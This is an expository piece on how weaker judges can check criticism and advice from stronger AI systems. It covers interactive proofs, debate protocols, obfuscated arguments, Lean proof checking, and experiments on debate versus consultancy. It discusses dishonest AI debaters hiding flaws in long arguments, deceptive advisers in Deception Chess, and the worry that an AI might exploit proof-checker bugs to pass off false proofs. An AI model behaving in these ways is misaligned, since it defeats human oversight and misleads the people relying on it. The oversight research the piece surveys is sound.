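In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, among the primes. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. This reportedly took him "three years of Sundays". Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the result in a few minutes, without knowing how Cole found the factors or how good a mathematician he was.

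Finding an answer takes so much more work than checking it because it means testing many candidates instead of just one. Someone who tried the primes in order would have to reject more than ten million of them before reaching Cole's smaller factor.

Reports of defects suit this kind of checking because one example is enough to establish a defect, though no example can show that a piece of work is sound. Popper made the same point with his black swan, which is enough to disprove the claim that all swans are white. An amateur can therefore check an AI system's report of a defect on page seven far more easily than they can check whether it was right to report none on page four.

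Even a critic with a high false-alarm rate can be useful if its objections are easy to check. Suppose 20 per cent of proofs are flawed and a critic objects to every proof, so an objection alone is no evidence of a flaw. Each objection includes a supposed counterexample, which is genuine whenever the proof is flawed. If you accept 99 per cent of genuine counterexamples and 1 per cent of false ones, accepting one raises the chance of a flaw to 96 per cent. The critic's bad judgment only wastes the time you spend on false alarms.

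### What to ask for

Some criticisms are much easier to check than others. The table starts with the easiest.

| Criticism | What the recipient can ask for | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample | The exact case, worked through | Whether the case meets the assumptions of the claim |
| A misquotation | The edition and page, with the surrounding sentences | Whether the error affects the argument |
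| Code that fails when run | The input, the expected and actual outputs, and the software versions | Whether the expected output is the right one |
| A disputed inference | The exact line, and a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion false | Whether that situation is really possible |
| A judgment of taste or strategy | A prediction with a date, and a result that would make the critic withdraw | Nearly everything, until the result is known |

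A recipient should do the first three checks personally, because an AI system can invent a quotation or describe a test it never ran. These checks take minutes and need little skill, but someone still has to decide whether the fault matters.

A good question can make a criticism easier to check. If the mathematician claims only that the swap of limits on page four is invalid, the objection is a disputed inference. The amateur can ask for the calculation in both orders, using the quantities on page four. If the two orders give different answers, such as 0 and 1, the objection becomes a counterexample. If the mathematician can't produce such a case, the amateur can at least ask which theorem would permit the swap and which of its conditions the proof doesn't meet.

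You can rarely check a judgment of taste directly, but you can check a prediction based on it. An editor who says that a chapter drags could predict that at least five of eight test readers will stop reading before it ends. If seven of them finish the chapter, the editor was wrong about those readers, and the author can see that without any editorial skill.

### Unpredictable questions

Sometimes a critic perceives something that the recipient can't. Suppose a decorator says that a replacement tile doesn't match the others in your bathroom, but they look identical to you. You can mark the backs of the replacement and one of the originals, hold up one chosen by a coin toss, ask which it is, and repeat. If the tiles are identical, the decorator will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so if the decorator does that,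 you have excellent evidence that they can see a difference, even though you still can't.

This is an informal version of an interactive proof, which computer scientists began to study in the 1980s. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power and may lie. The verifier's advantage is that the prover can't predict the questions, so the test would be worthless if the decorator could see the coin.

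In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier can use this method to check any answer that a computer could find with a modest amount of memory, however long the computer needed. His protocol turns a logical claim into claims about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x − 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is x⁵⁰ can agree at no more than 50 values of x. If a prover gives the wrong polynomial and the verifier tests it at a value chosen at random from a million, the verifier will miss the error with a probability of at most 50 in a million. The verifier can't always calculate the correct value at that point directly, so the protocol reduces the calculation to a smaller question and repeats the process.

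The guarantee depends on a single lie producing wrong answers almost everywhere, which doesn't happen in ordinary arguments. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is false, the other 999 may be correct, and someone who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. Questioning a clever critic closely may still expose a bluff, but it doesn't offer the guarantee that Shamir's theorem does.

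### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A second expert can lead the verifier to the bad step, which random checks can't do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. If one debater can locate the error in a 1,000-step proof, it can identify which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

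*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a piece of software, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing its calculation. The second disputes a step that calls a library (a collection of ready-made code), saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

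Goldman's layperson also watches two experts argue but has to judge who argued better, whereas a judge in this kind of debate rules on only one small fact. The judge can accept the unchallenged steps because an opponent who wanted to win would have attacked the weakest one. That reasoning fails if the opponent is incompetent or if both debaters miss the same errors, as two copies of one AI system may.

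A debater can also cheat by making an ambiguous statement early on and later claiming whichever meaning is more convenient. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy that works for AI systems but not for people. They save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no information about the rest of the debate. The debater must then either commit to the details in advance or risk contradicting its copy. A user can do something similar with a chatbot by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and asking there what a statement meant.

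### Errors that neither side can locate

Halving the proof works only if the honest debater knows where the error is. Mersenne's mistake shows how that can fail. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime, but his method gave no information about its factors. For the next 27 years, mathematicians knew that Mersenne was wrong but couldn't name a factor. Suppose someone had defended him in 1880 by picking a number X and claiming that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. One of those claims had to be false, but Lucas couldn't have said which. If he had guessed, his opponent could have divided that range in two and made the same pair of claims again.

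Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no known method can factor in a reasonable time. The person making the bad argument doesn't know where the error is either, so questioning them won't reveal it.

Barnes and Christiano's debaters found that they could also construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To do this, you choose a claim that supports your answer, sounds like something an honest person would say, and is probably true if your answer is right but has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if it is wrong. You then defend that claim in the same way, and repeat. If your answer is wrong, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one of ten such claims is false (1 − 0.5¹⁰, if they are independent), but you needn't know which.

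The judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it must contain an error somewhere. The second debater could be honest and facing a bad argument, or dishonest and facing a good one, and nearly every step the judge checks will be correct in either case. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several.

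Someone who is told "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't say where" should therefore neither believe nor dismiss it automatically, but ask how the critic knows that a mistake exists. Lucas could truthfully have said the same thing, and he was credible because he had a separate proof that others could check.

### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution that no longer requires the critic to find the error. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into a few smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one for which she thinks Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. In the last round, a human judges a claim simple enough to assess directly. If Alice was right about the direction, she gains points according to how far Bob's figure was from the answer the next round gives. If she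 was wrong, she loses points.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and she and Bob both know that one is false but not which. Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's figure is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again among ten smaller claims, his figures will be off by about 0.01. Alice gains almost no points from a flaw she can't locate. If she is honest and Bob wrongly calls her claim improbable, he must eventually contradict either his own earlier figures or the human judge. Later rounds are worth more points, so she ends up ahead.

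Their theorem requires several assumptions:

- **Stability.** Small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion is wrong is at most ρε whenever the chance that each part is wrong is at most ε.
- **Provability.** An honest Alice must be able to answer correctly every smaller question that her argument raises.
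- **Comparable ability.** Bob's strategy draws on Alice's own abilities and needs somewhat more computation than hers. The amount grows exponentially with the number of claims she makes at each stage, so she must divide the problem into only a few parts at a time.
- **A reliable judge.** The human must be right about the simple claims at the end.

Stability is the most restrictive of these. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1 per cent chance of error in each study then means at most a 4 per cent chance that the majority is wrong. But many mathematical proofs need every step to be true. If such a proof has 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, and a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each step could add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

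The protocol rejects a true claim that has no stable argument, which is cautious but can mean ignoring good advice. Because the theorem assumes comparable ability, it doesn't protect a person who debates a much cleverer AI system alone. They would need an estimator on their side with ability similar to the AI's. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, not in every debate.

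One example of an error that is hard to see comes from an earlier version of the paper, which defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The last three of the six authors found and corrected the mistake.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can now avoid much of this difficulty by writing proofs in a form that a computer can check. The most popular system for this is a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

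OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows the value and limits of this. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but those three didn't. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

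When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but people must still judge whether that statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement as meaningful, but it won't accept any proof of it. A reader who knows Lean can spot the mistake in seconds.

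Longer statements are much harder to judge. Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof filled thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a wrong definition can also make a theorem trivially true.

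The code may also prove less than the paper's main result, as it did for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. For instance, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

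The checker may also contain mistakes. AI systems became good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI system might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner hadn't seen any system do this without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), but still supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in writing a new checker and proving that it is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used this checker to verify it.

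Lean now comes with several kernels, the programs that check proofs, and users can run a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that users must still trust, among other things, the consistency of set theory and the compiler that builds the kernel. One of the new kernels is a translation of Breitner's kernel into another programming language, so a fault in one language's software is unlikely to affect both.

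Ordinary mathematicians can use these methods too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions for verifying one's own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. The amateur could use the methods to support the reply that the quantities on page four only increase as m and n grow. It is a theorem that the order of the limits doesn't matter in such cases, and the fraction m/(m + n) is no counterexample, because it falls as n grows. Hardwig's rule would require the mathematician to judge the reply, but that is no longer necessary if Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The amateur and the mathematician can then turn to whether the quantities on page four do increase in both m and n.

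The amateur would learn much less from a failed attempt, because the AI system may just have been unable to write the proof. A successful attempt can also mislead if the amateur asks for a Lean proof of the whole theorem, because the system may prove it a different way and the swap on page four could still be invalid.

### Is checking usually easier than finding?

You can check an answer from an adviser far cleverer than you if it comes with short, complete evidence, as in factorisation and formal proof. Much advice comes without such evidence, so checking won't always make such an adviser safe to use. A chess program may recommend the best move in a position, but to confirm that it is best you would have to rule out all the others, which is as hard as finding the best move yourself.

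Code is a more everyday example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it is difficult to identify bugs just by reading a program. It may take an hour to write a program that seems to work and months to establish that it never fails. Research papers are also starting to take longer to check than to produce. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A human referee would probably need longer than that to check most of the papers.

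Experts also know things they can't spell out. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident of far more claims than they can prove to a layperson in steps the layperson can check. An expert's confidence may rest on concepts the layperson lacks, or on instincts trained by thousands of examples. The same is true of AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short enough for an AI system to judge but far too long once it is written out in steps a human could judge. People who accepted only criticism they could check would lose much of what an experienced doctor or editor has to offer.

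Even when checking is possible, people may do it badly. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which the method failed. Checking Heawood's specific objection was much easier than checking the proof, so it helps to ask a critic exactly where the fault is.

### A weak player and strong programs

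In chess, a weak judge can also use strong advisers by following their advice through to a result that anyone can read. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a 2015 blog post, notes that chess programs had outclassed people for more than a decade, yet people who chose between the moves of several programs had been beating the same programs playing alone. Some of these people were far from masters. Programs have improved greatly since then, so a human partner may no longer help, but the post's puzzles show how one could.

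In the simplest puzzle, every game ends in a win or a loss, and Alice has a program that plays perfectly except in one position. She doesn't know which position that is, and she can't tell a good move from a bad one. But she can recognise checkmate, and she can make the program play both sides of a game to the end. She proceeds as follows:

1. She tries the program's recommended move and lets the program finish the game against itself. If her side wins, she plays the move.
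2. If her side loses, she tries each of the other legal moves in the same way and switches to one that wins.
3. If every move loses, she keeps the recommended one.

This makes her a perfect player. If the program's one mistake is in the present position, its play afterwards is flawless, so she can tell from the trial games which moves really win. If the mistake comes later, it might make the recommended move appear to lose. If another move then appears to win, it really does, because the program makes only one mistake, so she can safely switch to it. With 30 legal moves and 80 moves left in the game, she must play through about 2,400 moves, which is easy for a computer.

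In a harder version of the puzzle, the program errs in two positions. According to the post, Alice can probably still play perfectly if the errors are related, meaning that one position can arise from the other through correct play. She would have to repeat the test at every position in the trial game, which takes much longer. The post leaves open the case of two unrelated errors. In another version, Alice has two programs, one perfect and one that makes up to two mistakes, and she doesn't know which is which. She can solve this by comparing trial games from both programs if the mistakes are related, but the post has no solution for unrelated ones. She may be able to cope with any fixed number of mistakes in each program, but the post presents this only as a suspicion.

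Alice succeeds because she knows how many mistakes her adviser can make and can always reach a result she can read. People who consult a doctor or an AI system rarely know how many mistakes their adviser can make, but they can sometimes arrange to reach a result they can read. The amateur choosing between the mathematician and the AI system on page four can calculate the quantities there with m = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, then swap the two values and calculate again. If the results are close to 0 and 1, the AI system almost certainly missed an error. If they are nearly equal, that is some support for the AI system, although the results might still differ for other values. The nurse deciding whether to become a statistician can't try both careers first. She might spend a few weekends analysing hospital data, but she would learn more about whether she enjoys the work than about where she will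 be in 15 years.

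## Can weaker judges tell good advice from bad in experiments?

Alice could test a move by letting her program play the game to the end. Most people can't test advice this way before deciding, and researchers have measured how well they do. In the usual experiment, a judge chooses between two answers to a question that is too hard for them. One or more better-informed advisers try to influence the choice, and some of them are mistaken or lying. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

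In a debate, two advisers defend opposite answers before a judge. In a "consultancy", the judge questions a single adviser, whom researchers usually tell to defend the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The amateur's position on page four is closer to that of a debate judge, because the mathematician and the AI system disagree there and could each answer the other.

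### Chess with lying advisers

In 2023 a group of volunteers organised two games of "Deception Chess" to test whether people could get useful help from AI systems that might be deceiving them. A weak player faced a computer opponent and had three advisers who were much better at chess. One adviser was honest, and the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

The first player, Alex, had a rating of roughly 800 to 900, against 1,500 to 1,600 for his advisers and perhaps 1,200 to 1,300 for the computer. He won, but he ended up 70 per cent sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. At one point the honest adviser mistakenly recommended a queen move, and Alex rightly followed a liar who argued for a quieter one. Later he suspected a trick and rejected a sacrifice that the honest adviser thought would win easily. The liars also helped him by giving mostly good advice in the first half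 of the game to gain his trust.

The second player, Max, was new to chess and lost. He was sure one adviser, Blake, was lying, yet he followed Blake's advice on the move that decided the game. With time running out, Max captured a rook and left his queen open to capture, although the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. Max couldn't follow a line of play for more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one struggled to show that his were better.

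Two games are too few to show how often players recognize bad advice. The opponents and the gaps in skill also differed, and nobody played comparison games with three honest advisers or with none. Max kept misreading chess notation and might have lost anyway. But the games do show that judging advisers and judging advice are separate tasks, because Alex won while trusting a liar and Max lost even though he had identified one.

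### Two advisers or one

In theory, debate should help a judge because an opponent can point out the faulty step in an argument, but the first experiments were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate between people didn't help judges answer questions about a text they hadn't had time to read.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with longer debates and skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could reveal short quotations, which the software verified. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy.

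Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, who had a reason to hide it. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

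When GPT-4 replaced the advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no adviser, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48, 54 and 76 per cent. When the researchers varied how persuasive the advisers were, AI judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters.

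Skill in argument makes wrong answers convincing as well as right ones. If a consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and always convinced the judge, the judge's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent. In a debate, greater skill makes both sides more persuasive, but Khan and colleagues found that it helped the side defending the right answer more, perhaps because that side had better quotations to choose from.

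### When the judge can see everything

In both of these experiments, the advisers knew more only because they had read the story. But a more capable critic of a proof reads the same text as an amateur and is better at reasoning about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and other subjects in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where the judge, a weaker AI model, saw everything the advisers saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but on these tasks it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

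Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a real adviser would. A single adviser convinced the AI judges as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so their being convinced was no evidence that the answer was right. Scott Alexander had said the same about himself and arguments about ancient history. Adding an opponent to argue the other side made the judges slightly less accurate when the adviser had chosen the right answer and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one.

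*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary criticism. A strong AI model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers tried five pairs of strong and weak models and scored each judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

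In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so its criticism couldn't help. The judges also checked less for themselves. One judge did its own verification in at least 67 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31 per cent with one. It treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it. Both problems appeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

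Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed hardly any verdicts. On the programming problems, a second adviser who defended its own answer did not help as much as a critic. If people resemble these AI judges, the amateur would gain more from getting one independent critique and checking its claims than from reading a long argument between two systems.

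Weak judges may also do better when advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judge did 6.3 per cent better on average with this procedure, while stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. The procedure offers less protection when the advisers share a mistake, because they will then agree on it.

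### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion beforehand, whereas people who receive criticism usually do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, and arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The five experiments had a total of 507 participants.

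Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent, although they became more confident. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and finished only 8 points above it.

Participants' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the whole sample. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Having participants discuss the debate together afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

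Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts, after instructing some to begin with the false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one. In panels of different models, the reverse was true.

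### When the adviser is usually right

Experiments in which an adviser defends the wrong answer half of the time are a useful test of judges, but they don't closely resemble consulting a doctor or a chatbot. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer multiple-choice questions with help from an AI assistant that was meant to be helpful but often made mistakes. On specialised exam questions, people alone scored 57 per cent, the model alone scored between 57 and 66, depending on how the researchers prompted it, and people using the model scored 75. On questions about stories that people had only five minutes to read, people alone scored 49 per cent, the model alone scored 59 to 67, and people using the model scored 77.

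These results are limited evidence that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable adviser. They came from four people per task, after the researchers had excluded the best performer from each group of five. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which isn't possible when nobody knows it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and proposed a simpler explanation. On the exam questions, people could answer when they knew the answer and defer to the model when they didn't. They would then beat both the model and their own unaided score without assessing any arguments. Consistent with this, participants sent 4.5 messages on average when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and a second set of data showed the same pattern more strongly. If cross-examining the model had produced the gain, we might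 expect longer conversations to have led to right answers more often.

A rough calculation shows what score this strategy could produce. The exam questions had four options, so if people working alone either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 57 per cent means that they knew 43 per cent of the answers (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57). If they accepted the model's answer to everything else, and it was right 57 per cent of the time, they would score about 76 per cent, close to the 75 per cent they actually scored.

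The evidence is only suggestive. Hard questions lead to both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. The calculation also assumes that the model did as well on the questions people couldn't answer as on the rest, which probably overestimates the model. On the story questions, the same calculation predicts 72 per cent, but people achieved 77 per cent, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between long conversations and mistakes. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, so some of the difference may have come from checking.

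### Questions outside the judge's knowledge

If the gain on exam questions came from what people already knew, it should disappear when they know almost nothing. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people and questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each participant answered four two-option questions with advice from GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They could question it as much as they liked, and the instructions recommended tactics that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to expose contradictions.

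Participants scored 55 per cent before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73 per cent, compared with 69 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but they did clearly better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, so it needs repeating, though the result agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges. But reading both arguments also made people less willing to trust a model that was usually right, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

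In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had changed to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking the question in several ways. Those tactics would be much less useful with an adviser whose mistakes were consistent.

### More research and more confidence

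Seven minutes per question with no outside sources may not be a fair test. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 such questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or about 16 hours per person. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and its reasoning. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

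The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the group without it 74. Neither did better than someone who accepted GPT-4's answer every time without doing research. In the first wave of participants, the list made people slightly less accurate. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert. A second wave, who earned an extra $15 for almost every right answer, did no better overall.

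Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's answer, including claims irrelevant to the choice.

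For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4's explanation began by translating the opening phrase, which was identical in both. Someone who looks up that phrase and finds the translation correct will probably trust GPT-4 more, but will have learned almost nothing about which option is right.

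Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73 per cent. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers made the best participants less accurate, but the possibility is worth testing in a larger study.

### Does judging beat deferring?

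These results suggest a demanding baseline for any method of assessing advice: the accuracy someone would get by always accepting the adviser's answer. The table applies this baseline to the experiments with human judges. All figures are percentages of right answers.

| Experiment | Always accepting the adviser's answer | Judging one adviser | Judging with arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
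| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | 50 | 78 | 88 |
| Carro and colleagues | 50 | 49 | 58 |
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57–66 | 75 | – |
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | 59–67 | 77 | – |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75 | 69 | 73 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 75 | 73–74 | – |

A judge who sometimes overrules an adviser is in effect a critic of the adviser's answers, with a detection rate *d* (the share of wrong answers the judge rejects) and a false-alarm rate *f* (the share of right answers the judge rejects). Suppose there are two options and the adviser is right with probability *q*. The judge's accuracy is then *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*d*. This is higher than *q* only if

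*d* ÷ *f* > *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

If the adviser is right half the time, the judge only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. If the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. At 90 per cent the ratio must exceed 9, and at 99 per cent it must exceed 99.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants rejected about 38 per cent of the model's wrong answers and 18 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of about 2. In every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 of its 25 mistakes but rejected about 13 of its 75 right answers. The judges in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies did better, rejecting 60 per cent of wrong answers and roughly 12 per cent of right ones. With that ratio of 5, judges would improve on an adviser who was right less than 83 per cent of the time. But those judges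 had certified quotations and knew that their adviser was equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer, which must have kept them alert.

Carro and colleagues' results show that people can be far less accurate when they judge for themselves than they would be if they deferred to an AI model. Before reading any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement about 85 per cent of the time. People who read a debate between two copies of a stronger model chose it 58 per cent of the time.

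Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method of this kind had helped human judges do better than with a modern AI model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment didn't make this comparison, because their consultant defended an assigned answer. Until someone does, the gains from debate show mainly that it helps people whose adviser is as likely to mislead as to inform them.

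But average accuracy isn't always the right comparison. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, judging would have been better than deferring if accepting a wrong answer did at least 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Someone who always defers will also never catch an adviser that is usually right but has a reason to lie about the question at hand, such as an AI system asked whether its own maker's product is safe.

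## How reliable is the criticism that AI systems give?

Anyone deciding whether to overrule an AI critic needs to know how often it is right. Researchers have measured this mainly on computer code and scientific papers, and most of the useful figures date from 2026. Some studies measure the critic's detection rate by planting errors and counting how many it finds. In others, experts judge whether each criticism is correct. Few studies provide much information about the false-alarm rate, because hardly anyone can certify that a long paper has no defects.

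### The first AI critics

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries. In one example of the task, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. People looking for flaws found about 50 per cent more of them when they could see the model's critiques. They also found the intended flaw about 50 per cent more often in summaries written to mislead. But even the large models' critiques seemed to leave out relevant knowledge that the models used in their yes-or-no verdicts.

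OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then rate critiques of it without knowing who or what had written them. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. These reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63 per cent of the time.

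CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints, and the researchers could adjust this tradeoff by changing how strongly they rewarded length. The best compromise came from contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete any comments they disagreed with. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. But these contractors could read code, so the result doesn't show that a layperson could filter a critique equally well.

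### What 45 scientists thought of 2,960 criticisms

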